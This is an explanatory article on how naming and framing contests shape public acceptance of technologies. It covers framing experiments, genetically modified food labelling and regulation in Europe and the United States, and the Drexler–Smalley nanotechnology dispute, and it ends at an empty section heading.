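# How naming and framing contests shape public acceptance of autonomous systems

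## What a naming contest is and how its effects are measured

Newspapers usually call a small aircraft with no pilot on board a "drone", while manufacturers and aviation regulators often prefer "unmanned aircraft system". A naming contest occurs when rival groups publicly push different words for the same technology. Such contests have arisen over food, weapons, cars and artificial intelligence, and several concern machines with some autonomy, the capacity to act without a person directing each step. Companies, campaigners and governments put money and effort into these disputes because they expect the word to change public acceptance, meaning people's willingness to support, use or tolerate the technology. Often they expect it to change the law too. Much of the basic research on whether words have such effects concerns disease, nuclear power and abortion, but its methods and disputes also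 apply to machines.

### Names and frames

A name picks out a thing, while a frame presents a subject selectively. The standard definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), where to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The aspects a frame omits may matter as much as those it includes. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news coverage of foreign affairs. Reporters identified a civil war abroad as a problem, traced it to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and presented American support for the other side as the solution.

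A name can call up a frame in a word or two. Entman, borrowing an example from the sociologist William Gamson, writes that once a term like "affirmative action" is widely accepted, a speaker who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not being understood. But people can easily use a name without the frame it usually calls up. A rescue service can say "drone" when talking about lost hikers, and a civil liberties group can say "unmanned aircraft system" when talking about police surveillance. So a manufacturer could win the naming contest by persuading everyone to drop "drone" and still lose the argument about surveillance.

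The most famous framing experiment compared two descriptions of the same outcomes rather than contested names. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 students read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A. Another 155 students read about the same outcomes described as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die, while under programme D there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C, although its outcome was the same as A's.

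Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reversal to the point from which people measure an outcome. In their account, readers of the "saved" version start from 600 deaths and count gains, and people tend to be cautious with gains. Readers of the "die" version start from no deaths and count losses, which people tend to gamble to avoid. The change in wording shifted choices by 50 percentage points, although the facts were the same. The two versions differed in how they described the outcomes, and the programmes had only letters for names, so the result doesn't show that a company can gain 50 points by renaming a product.

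Most political framing brings forward different considerations rather than restating identical facts. Entman cites surveys in which a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A new name for a technology falls between these two kinds of framing. It refers to the same object, as "200 saved" and "400 die" refer to the same outcome, but it brings associations that the old name lacked.

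### When frames compete

Outside the laboratory, people seldom hear only one frame. William Gamson and Andre Modigliani (1989), in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, followed American coverage of nuclear energy from 1945 until after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, using television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns. They treated the coverage as a contest between "packages", each a frame with its own images and slogans. Until well into the 1960s, a package about progress, in which peaceful uses of the atom would redeem the bomb, had almost no competition. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966, the accident got little attention. By the time of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, opponents had introduced rival packages. One, about public accountability, portrayed nuclear companies as putting profit before safety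 and answering to nobody. Another portrayed nuclear power as a runaway technology that had slipped out of human control. After the accident these became the main ways of interpreting the news, as Big Think recounts in *Going Nuclear*, and *Time* ran a picture of the plant on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare".

So what an accident meant to people depended on which frames were already available for it to confirm. Gamson and Modigliani attributed the success of a package to its fit with wider cultural themes, to organised sponsors who kept promoting it, and to the working habits of journalists. They did not claim that coverage dictates opinion, and the polls after Three Mile Island support their caution. *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, published in Resources, describes a fairly mild long-term reaction. In one series of polls more people still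 favoured building new plants than opposed it, though by a narrower margin than before. People who already liked nuclear power could point out that nobody was hurt and the emergency systems had worked, while people who disliked it thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) tested this kind of competition in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*. They gave adults and students different mixtures of arguments about a plan to manage urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some participants saw only one side, some saw both, and some saw the same argument more than once. Chong and Druckman had already classified the arguments as strong or weak according to how persuasive other people found them. Strength mattered more than repetition. Strong arguments from opposite sides tended to offset each other, leaving people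 closer to the position their own values suggested, while a strong argument still moved opinion when paired with a weak opposing one. This suggests that an experiment in which each person sees a single name may overstate that name's effect when people also see the other side's name in the news.

### Three routes from a word to an outcome

A name can matter by changing how individuals judge a technology. People who read one name rather than another may see the technology as more dangerous (a change in risk perception, which is distinct from the measured danger) or be less willing to use it. Industries that hire consultants to find a better word usually hope to change these judgements, and survey experiments can test whether a name does so.

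A word can also determine what a law covers. A legal definition is the wording in a law or standard that determines which products or systems a rule applies to. It has this effect whether or not the public knows the term, so the evidence comes from statutes and court decisions, not surveys.

Finally, a word can attract attention and allies. Campaigns need a phrase for headlines and bill titles, and organisations that disagree about much else can unite behind one. Researchers look for this effect in the amount of news coverage, the membership of coalitions and the agendas of parliaments. A slogan could succeed in these ways without changing the average survey answer.

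An American dispute of the 1990s shows all three. *Toward a Theory Relating Political Discourse, Media, and Public Opinion* (Simon and Jerit, 2007) examines the fight over an abortion procedure that doctors call intact dilation and extraction. Abortion opponents coined the term "partial-birth abortion" for it. An earlier attempt, "brain suction abortion", had failed to catch on, possibly because it was too graphic. The newer term caught on, appearing 14 times as often as the medical one in the newspapers that Simon and Jerit studied. Congress repeatedly passed bans on the procedure, and President Clinton vetoed two of them.

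In *Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000), however, the Supreme Court struck down Nebraska's ban, partly because its text was broad enough to cover a much more common procedure. Congress kept the name in a 2003 federal ban but defined the procedure more narrowly, and the Court, which had two new members by then, upheld that law in 2007. A campaign can get the public to use its term and still lose in court because of how the law defines it. The eight cases that follow, from genetically modified food to the official renaming of AI, can be compared along the same routes, by how the word affected judgement, the reach of the law, and attention and alliances.

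### How a wording experiment works

In a wording experiment, researchers randomly give people different words for the same thing and compare their answers. Suppose a city wants to know whether residents would accept a small bus that drives itself. It recruits 1,000 people and randomly assigns each to one of two groups. Everyone reads the same paragraph about the route, the top speed and the remote operator who can stop the bus, except that the vehicle is called a "self-driving shuttle" in one group's version and an "automated shuttle" in the other's. Everyone then answers whether they would support a trial on their street.

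The word each person read was assigned at random, so the groups should differ only by chance in age, politics and every other trait. If support differs by more than chance would explain, the word is responsible. That difference, with the description held constant, is the name effect. Researchers have used this design to study the word "drone" and anthropomorphic language about AI, which attributes human capacities such as thinking to a machine.

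How much is "more than random variation"? For two groups of *n* people each, with a share *p* of each group answering yes, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With answers near 50 percent and 500 people per wording, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two wordings is 1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 6.2 percentage points either way. With 1,000 people per wording, it is about 4.4 points.

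In a hypothetical survey, 54 percent support the "automated" shuttle and 49 percent support the "self-driving" one. With 500 people per wording, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 5-point gap runs from about −1 to +11 points. The data are consistent with the wording having no effect, but also with it changing support by about 10 points. Researchers would report no statistically significant effect, and a careless reader would conclude that the name makes no difference. With 1,000 people per wording, the interval for the same gap runs from about 0.6 to 9.4 points, so the effect is statistically significant, though its size remains very uncertain.

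A null result therefore rules out only large effects. With 500 people per wording, the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of about 9 points. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, and the city would need about 4,800 per wording to bring the margin down to 2 points. Two points can decide a referendum, so an ordinary survey may miss an effect that matters in politics. About 150 people per version were enough for Tversky and Kahneman because their gap of 50 points was much larger than the margin of about 10.

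### Changing the name and changing the description

A design of this kind isolates the effect of the name only if nothing else changes. If one group reads about a "self-driving shuttle" and another about an "automated shuttle under the supervision of a remote operator", the second group also learns that there is an operator. If that group feels safer, researchers can't tell whether the reason is the operator or the word "automated". Campaigns in real naming contests mostly change the name and the information together. Researchers can separate the two effects by pairing each of two names with each of two descriptions, but this creates four groups and calls for a larger sample.

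People also take information from names. A reader with no other details may treat "self-driving" as a factual claim that nobody needs to watch the road. A full paragraph of description corrects that impression, but it may also shrink the measured effect of the name. Headlines and advertisements usually lack such a description, so an experiment that includes one tests a narrower question than how a name affects people who see it in an advertisement.

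In their own experiment, in the summer of 2001, Simon and Jerit changed only one name in a *New York Times* article about the proposed ban. One group read the original, which used the word "fetus" 16 times. Another read it with "baby" in all 16 places, and a third read a version that alternated the two words. A control group read nothing. All participants then marked their position on a scale from 1, strong support for keeping the procedure legal, to 7, strong opposition.

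| What participants read | People | Average opposition to the procedure (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| "Fetus" only | 50 | 3.96 |
| Both words, alternating | 49 | 4.84 |
| "Baby" only | 51 | 4.84 |
| No article | 35 | 4.91 |

The versions of the article differed only in whether they used "baby" or "fetus", and readers' average responses were almost 0.9 of a scale point apart. But the groups were small. The published averages and spreads give a 95 percent margin of about 0.8 of a point either way, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the measured gap. Significant results from groups this small also tend to overstate the effect, because only a gap of about 0.8 or more would count as significant.

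Readers of the mixed article answered just like readers of the "baby" article, and Simon and Jerit concluded that people choose between competing words rather than averaging them. If that is right, rival names need not cancel out as Chong and Druckman's strong arguments tended to, and a word with enough emotional pull can shape opinion even when the other side's word appears just as often. The data are too thin to settle this. Plain averaging would give the mixed article a score of about 4.4, and with 49 readers, the gap between that and the observed 4.84 could easily be due to chance.

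### One reading and years of repetition

The control group may be the most instructive of the four, because people who read no article were already as opposed to the procedure as those who read "baby" 16 times. Reading "baby" had not changed the level of opposition, so the whole difference between the two words came from the readers of "fetus". Simon and Jerit suggest that the public debate had fixed the association with "baby" before the experiment began. Without a control group, a researcher would see that the two words had different effects but could easily attribute the difference to the wrong one. Timing matters for the same reason. A test late in a naming contest adds one more exposure to thousands, so a familiar word may show no effect because people have already absorbed it.

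To study repetition outside the laboratory, Simon and Jerit counted how often members of Congress and the *New York Times* used "baby" rather than "fetus" when they discussed the procedure, week by week from 1996 to 2000. Usage in Congress helped to predict later usage in the paper's news stories, but not the reverse. When the share of "baby" rose in Congress, its share in the news rose by 0.06, compared with an average of 0.22, and the increase lasted about four weeks. This is good evidence that politicians' vocabulary reached reporters. The evidence that it went on to influence the public is weaker. Support for a ban appeared to rise and fall with the word's share of the coverage, but Simon and Jerit had only 12 poll results for the whole period, too few to separate any effect of the word from that of the rest of the campaign for a ban.

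## Genetically modified food and its changing labels

Biologists learned to alter an organism's genes directly in the early 1970s, and the practice has since had at least eight names. Scientists, investors, campaigners and legislators each supplied some of them, often to escape the associations of an earlier name. The choice of words has mattered in both public debate and law. In Europe, the definition of a "genetically modified organism" determines which plants need official authorisation before farmers may sow them.

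### From "recombinant DNA" to "GMO"

The scientists who first joined DNA from different organisms called the product "recombinant DNA". The term described a molecule in a test tube, which suited people who wanted to discuss laboratory safety. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments, and the following year researchers met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The term "genetic engineering" was older and better known to the public. Jack Williamson had used it in his 1951 science fiction novel *Dragon's Island*, and critics liked it because it drew attention to the engineers.

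Companies preferred the word "biotechnology", which the Hungarian engineer Karl Ereky had coined in 1919 for making goods from raw materials with the help of living things. When firms began to offer gene splicing to investors around 1980, they could use the word to place it alongside brewing, baking and making penicillin. Defenders of the technology still argue that it continues older practices. In *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard*, Smith begins the case against mandatory labels by pointing out that people have genetically modified plants and animals for thousands of years.

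Paul Lewis, who taught English at Boston College, coined "Frankenfood" in a letter that the *New York Times* printed in June 1992. He was objecting to a policy that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had announced in May, under which it would treat food from genetically engineered crops much like any other food, with no routine approval and no special label. Lewis jokingly proposed that the villagers light their torches and head for the castle. His joke contains a whole frame in Entman's sense, with a monster as the problem, reckless science as the cause, and public revolt as the remedy.

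Regulators needed a term that covered bacteria, plants and animals. A 1990 European directive on releasing altered organisms into the environment made "genetically modified organism" a legal category. The term was bland, and "modified" is milder than "engineered", but the dispute over modified food gave it a bad reputation. Within a decade European campaigners were using "GMO" (or "OGM", in French) as a term of reproach, and American food companies later made "Non-GMO" a selling point.

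### Did hostile names turn Europe against GM food?

European opposition to GM food hardened in the second half of the 1990s. Supermarkets withdrew GM ingredients, and the EU approved no new GM crops from late 1998 to 2004. In the same years, genetically engineered maize and soybeans spread through the American food supply with little protest. The word "Frankenfood" can't by itself explain this difference, because it was coined in an American newspaper and was available on both sides of the Atlantic. Many scientists and executives still blamed the vocabulary, especially "Frankenfood", for the European opposition, and nanotechnology researchers later worried that their field would face similar opposition.

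The best evidence on the milder names comes from the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey. From 1991 its interviewers asked half of the sample whether "biotechnology" would improve life over the next 20 years, have no effect or make things worse, and the other half the same question about "genetic engineering". "Biotechnology" tended to get the more hopeful answers. Each country had about 1,000 respondents, or 500 per word, so national estimates of the gap between the two words are rough, with a margin of error of about 6 points. For all the member states together, the margin is under 2 points.

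This experiment did test wording, but it is weak evidence about food. The interviewers didn't describe the technology, so respondents had to supply their own description. A respondent may think of medicines on hearing "biotechnology" and of cloned animals on hearing "genetic engineering". The trend over time is also hard to explain by names. Europeans' optimism about the technology in general fell between 1991 and 1999 and then recovered, while their support for GM food stayed low.

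Sales of tomato puree are better evidence of what shoppers would do. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling puree made from genetically modified tomatoes. They labelled it as genetically modified and charged less for it than for ordinary puree. Customers bought more than a million tins, so the words "genetically modified" did not deter them. Sales collapsed only around 1998 and 1999, as the national argument grew and newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein food".

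The usual rival explanation is BSE, or mad cow disease. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. After that, the public trusted official assurances about new foods less. The timing fits, because the first large shipments of American GM soybeans reached European ports that autumn.

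BSE can't be the whole explanation either. Shoppers kept buying the tomato puree long after the announcement. And if fear of BSE drove the rejection of GM food, opposition should have been strongest in Britain, which had by far the most infected cattle, but it was arguably stronger in Austria. In April 1997 more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming, more than four years before the country found its first case of BSE. They called it by a neutral name, *Gentechnik* ("gene technology").

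Distrust of regulators explains more of the difference between Europe and America. In *Worlds Apart?* (1999), George Gaskell and colleagues compared European and American surveys and found that Americans trusted the agencies responsible for food considerably more. Europeans were also more likely to hold alarming beliefs, such as that only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes. Such comparisons can't establish whether the distrust came before the dislike, since people who dislike a technology may come to distrust the officials who approve it.

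Apart from the role of officials, the puree and the soybeans differed in how easily shoppers could avoid them. Customers could see the puree and leave it on the shelf. American exporters had mixed GM soybeans with ordinary ones, and soya goes into many processed foods, so shoppers could not tell whether they were eating GM soya. Hostile words probably helped newspapers and campaign groups attract attention once people had this complaint, but the evidence that the words created it is weak. In Britain the headlines also appeared alongside disputed safety claims and a public attack on GM crops by Prince Charles, so nobody can isolate their effect.

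### Regulating the product or the process

The United States and Europe took different legal approaches to genetically modified food before any of it reached shops. In 1986 the American government decided that existing agencies would judge the products of biotechnology under existing laws, mainly by their characteristics, such as what a new tomato contains. European legislators instead based regulation on how an organism was made. Their directive covers any organism whose genetic material has been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Unlike other plants, those that meet this definition need a risk assessment and an authorisation, and food made from them needs a label.

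One small change in one gene can let an oilseed rape plant survive a weedkiller. A breeder can get this change by treating thousands of seeds with a chemical that causes random mutations and then searching for a survivor, or by making it directly with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The gene may be identical either way, and a laboratory may be unable to tell which method was used. European law exempted plants produced by mutagenesis, the deliberate causing of mutations, because breeders had used chemicals and radiation for decades. It was unclear whether the exemption covered CRISPR.

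In a case brought by a French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and several other groups, the EU Court of Justice ruled on 25 July 2018 that organisms produced by mutagenesis are GMOs, and that only methods with a long record of safe use are exempt from the GMO rules. Gene-edited plants therefore fell under the full rules. Four months earlier, the US agriculture secretary, Sonny Perdue, had announced that his department would not regulate edited plants that could have come from traditional breeding. A European seed company could not change the legal status of its edited oilseed rape by renaming it, because that required a new law.

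### "Gene-edited", "precision-bred" and "new genomic techniques"

Scientists and breeders promoted the term "gene editing" to distinguish small changes in a plant's own DNA from transgenesis, the insertion of genes from another species, which people associated with "GMO". "Editing" suggests correcting a text. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, has compared it to a scalpel, while others have likened transgenesis to a blacksmith's hammer (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). Both comparisons are about accuracy, so they don't answer objections to patents or to the power of seed companies, which have been as much a part of the European dispute as safety.

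British ministers went further and put the claim of precision into the name of a statute, the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, which applies in England. An organism is "precision bred" if every change that modern biotechnology made to it could also have arisen through traditional breeding or natural processes. This definition depends on the resulting changes, not on how precisely the breeder made them. The detailed rules for plants took effect on 13 November 2025, so England already has a route to market for edited crops. Producers don't have to label the food as precision bred, although regulators keep a public register. The Act also covers edited farm animals, but ministers must make further regulations before anyone can sell them under it.

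The European Commission chose the term "new genomic techniques", or NGTs, for a 2021 study that member states had requested. The term leaves out "modified" and "organism", and opponents responded by calling the plants "new GMOs". National governments in the Council adopted the resulting law on 21 April 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026). The European Parliament approved it on 17 June.

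Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes the two categories the law creates. NGT-1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once authorities have verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and remain under the GMO rules, with risk assessment and authorisation. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticidal substances can't be classed as NGT-1. The CRISPR-edited oilseed rape from the earlier example would therefore still count as a GMO, while an equivalent plant produced by chemical mutation would still be exempt.

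The Fresh Produce Consortium's *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques* (2026) describes this as a shift from judging the method to judging the final plant. The shift is partial. The full title of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) still refers to plants "obtained by certain new genomic techniques". Organic farmers may use neither category, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. Suppliers must label NGT-1 seed so that growers can avoid it, but the food will carry no label for shoppers. Edited animals and microorganisms have no comparable route, according to Regnault-Roger and colleagues. The new rules apply from two years after the law enters into force, so the old GMO rules continue to govern edited plants in the EU until 2028.

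The new name hasn't yet displaced the old ones. *European Parliament backs new GMO rules* (Mishra, 2026) used "GMO", the term the Commission had avoided. *EU lawmakers vote to commercialise gene-edited crops* (Clarke, 2026), which reported the same vote to farmers, used the breeders' term, "gene-edited".

### "Bioengineered", the American label

In the United States, a dispute over labels produced another term, "bioengineered". A 2014 Vermont law required the words "produced with genetic engineering" on packaged food from 1 July 2016. Food companies don't make separate products for one small state, and they feared different rules in other states, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *New Bioengineered aka GM Food Disclosure Law* (2021). Within weeks, Congress overrode the state laws and ordered the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to write a national standard for "bioengineered"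 food, a term that Congress preferred to "genetically engineered", as The National Provisioner (2016) reported. USDA still used the more common term in a letter to Senator Debbie Stabenow, printed in the Congressional Record (2016), where it called the bill "the GMO labeling legislation".

The statutory definition uses vocabulary from the 1970s. A food is bioengineered if it contains genetic material modified "through in vitro recombinant deoxyribonucleic acid (DNA) techniques" and the change does not occur in nature and could not be produced by conventional breeding. Lawyers noticed at once that the definition was narrower than the term. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Labeling Flying Pig Bacon and Not Much Else (For Now)* (2016) describes this mismatch and counts the narrow definition as a win for businesses.

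The Act allowed USDA to accept a term similar to "bioengineered" on labels. Many people who commented on USDA's draft asked for "GMO" or "genetic engineering", which shoppers knew. USDA's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018) rejected both terms. USDA argued that Congress had used "bioengineered", that the word described the technology accurately, and that a single term would cause less confusion. It promised to teach the public what the word meant. Companies may add "GMO" to the package, but doing so doesn't satisfy the law.

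Campaigners saw an attempt to hide the facts behind a pleasant word. AlterNet's *Trump Administration's New Orwellian GMO Labels Won't Actually Say 'GMO'* (2018) attacked the draft symbols for their sunbursts and smiling faces. USDA then dropped the two designs that commenters had likened to smiley faces and replaced "BE" on the third with "bioengineered". The National Corn Growers Association was pleased that the rule gave consumers information "without stigmatizing important, safe technology", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA bioengineered labeling rules reignite GMO transparency debate*.

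The argument over the word drew attention away from the exemptions, which had more effect on which products carried a label. Restaurants and very small manufacturers don't have to disclose anything. Milk and meat don't count as bioengineered merely because the animal ate GM feed. Up to 5 percent of an ingredient can be bioengineered without disclosure if its presence is accidental or technically unavoidable, compared with 0.9 percent in the EU. A tinned stew with pork as its main ingredient needs no disclosure even if it contains GM sweetcorn, but a soup that lists broth, carrots and chicken, in that order, may need it.

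The largest exemption covered refined food. Most American sugar beet and maize is genetically engineered, but refining removes or breaks up the DNA in sugar and oil. USDA decided that food did not "contain" modified genetic material if standard tests could not detect any. European rules require a label on oil made from GM crops even if no DNA survives.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

A group of retailers and campaign organisations sued over the word "bioengineered", the treatment of refined foods and the use of QR codes. On 31 October 2025, in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, let USDA keep the word. The judges asked only whether the choice was reasonable, not whether it was the best one, and they accepted that "genetically engineered" might cover more techniques than the statute's definition did.

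Congress required federal labels for "bioengineered" foods but barred states from imposing their own labels on "genetically engineered" foods, a wider category. On USDA's reading, a food made with some newer technique could be genetically engineered without being bioengineered, in which case no federal rule would require a label and no state could require one. USDA has not decided in general which techniques would produce such foods.

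The plaintiffs won on refined foods. The judges reasoned that every test has a limit of detection, and that a food can contain modified DNA in amounts below it. USDA's rule did not define how sensitive a test had to be. A manufacturer could validate a refining process once and then stop testing, even if later methods could find the DNA. But the judges also pointed to another part of the Act that lets USDA set a minimum amount, so the department could bring back much of the exemption on a different legal basis. *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes a brief in which government lawyers called the mistake minor and argued that USDA "could adopt the same rule on remand".

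The QR codes had let companies keep the contested word off the package. The required text beside the code, "Scan here for more food information", did not mention genes. Based on a study that Congress had ordered, USDA concluded that such codes gave shoppers too little access to the information, but it kept the option and added a text-message option. The lower court had found the rules for both options unlawful but left them in force, and the appeals court told the lower court to set an end date.

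On 3 August 2026, the lower court cancelled the refined-food exemption and both digital options, effective 1 January 2028, and refused USDA's request for an extra year on the digital options. As of 26 August, USDA had not sent a replacement rule for White House review, according to Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026). Zimmerman's *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* (2026) reports that crisps and sodas made with refined maize oil or sugar are among the products affected.

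### Does a label warn or reassure?

Both sides of the American dispute assumed labels would affect shoppers. Opponents of mandatory labels thought shoppers would see them as warnings, because people expect a government to require labels only for things that might harm them. *Our Long, National GMO Labeling Nightmare Is Over* (2016), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, accused activists of wanting labels to mark the food as inherently suspect, and used its own term, "genetically improved". Others expected labels to reassure people by giving them control over what they ate.

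Researchers could test this in Vermont, where the labeling requirement lasted about four weeks before the federal law overrode it, but labels stayed on packages for months afterwards. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) combined 7,871 survey responses from before and after the labels appeared. They used a difference-in-difference design, which compares the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere over the same period. Telephone interviewers asked Vermonters how strongly they supported or opposed GMOs in the food supply, while an online survey asked people in other states how concerned they were that GM food was a health hazard. Higher scores mean more opposition or concern.

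| Survey | Vermont, opposition (1–5) | Rest of the US, concern (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| *Labels required in July 2016* | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

On a five-point scale, average opposition fell by about 0.24 points in Vermont after the labels appeared and rose by about 0.04 elsewhere. The difference of 0.28 points is statistically significant and amounts to about 7 percent. Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure, a 19 percent fall in opposition, comes from a model that allows for separate trends in Vermont and the rest of the country. The estimated effect in that model is 0.59 points.

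The larger figure depends on the assumption that opposition in Vermont, which was rising before July 2016, would have kept rising without labels. The model counts the distance from that projected rise as the effect of the labels, but three earlier surveys are a weak basis for a trend. The percentage also uses the level after labelling as its base. The fall is about 16 percent when measured against the level the model implies without labels.

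The choice of starting point matters even more. Opposition in March 2017 was almost the same as in March 2014, both in Vermont and elsewhere. Comparing only those two surveys gives an effect of −0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.17 either way. Most of the measured improvement is a fall from the peak in March 2016, just before the law took effect. Labels may have caused the fall, or opposition may have risen temporarily while the law was in the news and then returned to normal. Because one group was asked about the food supply and the other about personal health, the same event could also have moved their answers differently.

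So the evidence that labels reassure people is weaker than the 19 percent suggests, but the evidence against a large scare is fairly good. Opposition did not jump in any version of the comparison, even though Vermont's labels used "genetic engineering", one of the terms that industry had worked to keep off packages. Earlier experiments in Marco Costanigro and Jayson Lusk's *The signaling effect of mandatory labels on genetically engineered food* (2014) also found little sign that labels made people more worried about the technology. People were nevertheless willing to pay more to avoid a product with a "contains" label than to get one with a "does not contain" label, so a label can reduce a product's sales even if it doesn't change opinions of the technology.

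None of this evidence separates the effect of "bioengineered" from that of "GMO", because every Vermont label used the same term. An experiment that changed only the term on the package could do so, but researchers would also have to ask what people thought "bioengineered" meant, since some shoppers might be calm only because they had not understood it. Companies and campaigners sent USDA their own studies of the proposed labels, and disagreed about whether shoppers found them clear.

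Kolodinsky and Lusk do not establish the reason for the Vermont result. One possibility is that the label gave shoppers a sense of control. In a Purdue University article by Wallheimer, Lusk suggests another, that shoppers who see the label on a brand they trust conclude that the ingredients must be acceptable. If USDA does not restore the refined-food exemption by January 2028, many more familiar brands will carry the word "bioengineered" in every state at once, so researchers will have no unlabelled state for comparison.

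## Nanotechnology and what the word covers

A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick. "Nanotechnology" has meant two kinds of work at this scale. One is the attempt to design machines that would assemble products molecule by molecule, which nobody has yet built. The other is the chemistry and materials science behind transparent sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers. Two groups wanted the word for these different technologies, and research money depended partly on which meaning governments adopted. In the GM food dispute, by contrast, rival groups used different words for one technology.

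### Assemblers, grey goo and a definition by size

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for very precise machining, but few people outside his field noticed. Drexler's book was about the "molecular assembler", a proposed device that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. He expected assemblers to build almost anything without pollution, open up the solar system and bring people something close to immortality (Baum, 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*).

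An assembler could also build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, after which both machines copy themselves, and so on. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth if they didn't run out of material. He called this the "gray goo" problem. The idea reached a much larger audience through a 2000 essay in *Wired* by the computer scientist Bill Joy and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*.

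The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in January 2000, defined the field by size, as the study and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where a material can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. Titanium dioxide makes paint white, for example, but particles a few tens of nanometres across are nearly transparent and still block ultraviolet light. The definition doesn't mention machines that build or copy anything. Chemists and physicists who had worked at this scale for years could apply for nanotechnology grants without changing their experiments.

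### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon, and was a leading advocate of the government programme. He thought assemblers were impossible and that talk of their dangers threatened public support for real research. Drexler challenged him in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three further letters between them.

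Drexler began by saying that he had introduced the word "nanotechnology" to describe what assemblers would make possible. Because people now used it for all sorts of current research, he wrote, he had renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing". He gave up exclusive use of "nanotechnology" but still wanted the national programme to pursue his goal, starting with an independent scientific review.

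The technical argument was about how an assembler would control atoms. In a 2001 article Smalley had described an assembler with tiny fingers that pick up single atoms. He argued that the fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat for enough of them to fit around the reaction. They would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them. Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would work like enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, which bring whole molecules together without holding every atom.

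Responding to the comparison with enzymes, Smalley wrote that those we know of work in water and so can't make steel, silicon or most of the other materials of modern industry. He asked Drexler to explain any chemistry he had that was as precise as enzymes but didn't need water. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers would direct conveyors and positioning devices, and unwanted reactions would be rare because molecules would meet only where the machine put them. In his last letter, Smalley denied that pushing two molecules together was enough. He argued that they would usually react in the wrong way unless a large, carefully shaped group of other atoms guided them, which would again require something like an enzyme.

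Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that could settle their dispute. Drexler relied on calculations and had not shown that there were enough reliable reactions to build a useful machine. Smalley gave good reasons to expect difficulty, but to prove such a machine impossible, he would have had to rule out every chemistry that works without water, not just the ones he knew.

They also accused each other of endangering public acceptance. Smalley had recently spoken to about 700 pupils near Houston and read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler thought that false reassurance would eventually fail and expose researchers to a backlash. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, presented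 the exchange as a failure to defend national policy in *Nobel Winner Smalley Responds to Drexler's Challenge*.

### What the narrower definition did to funding

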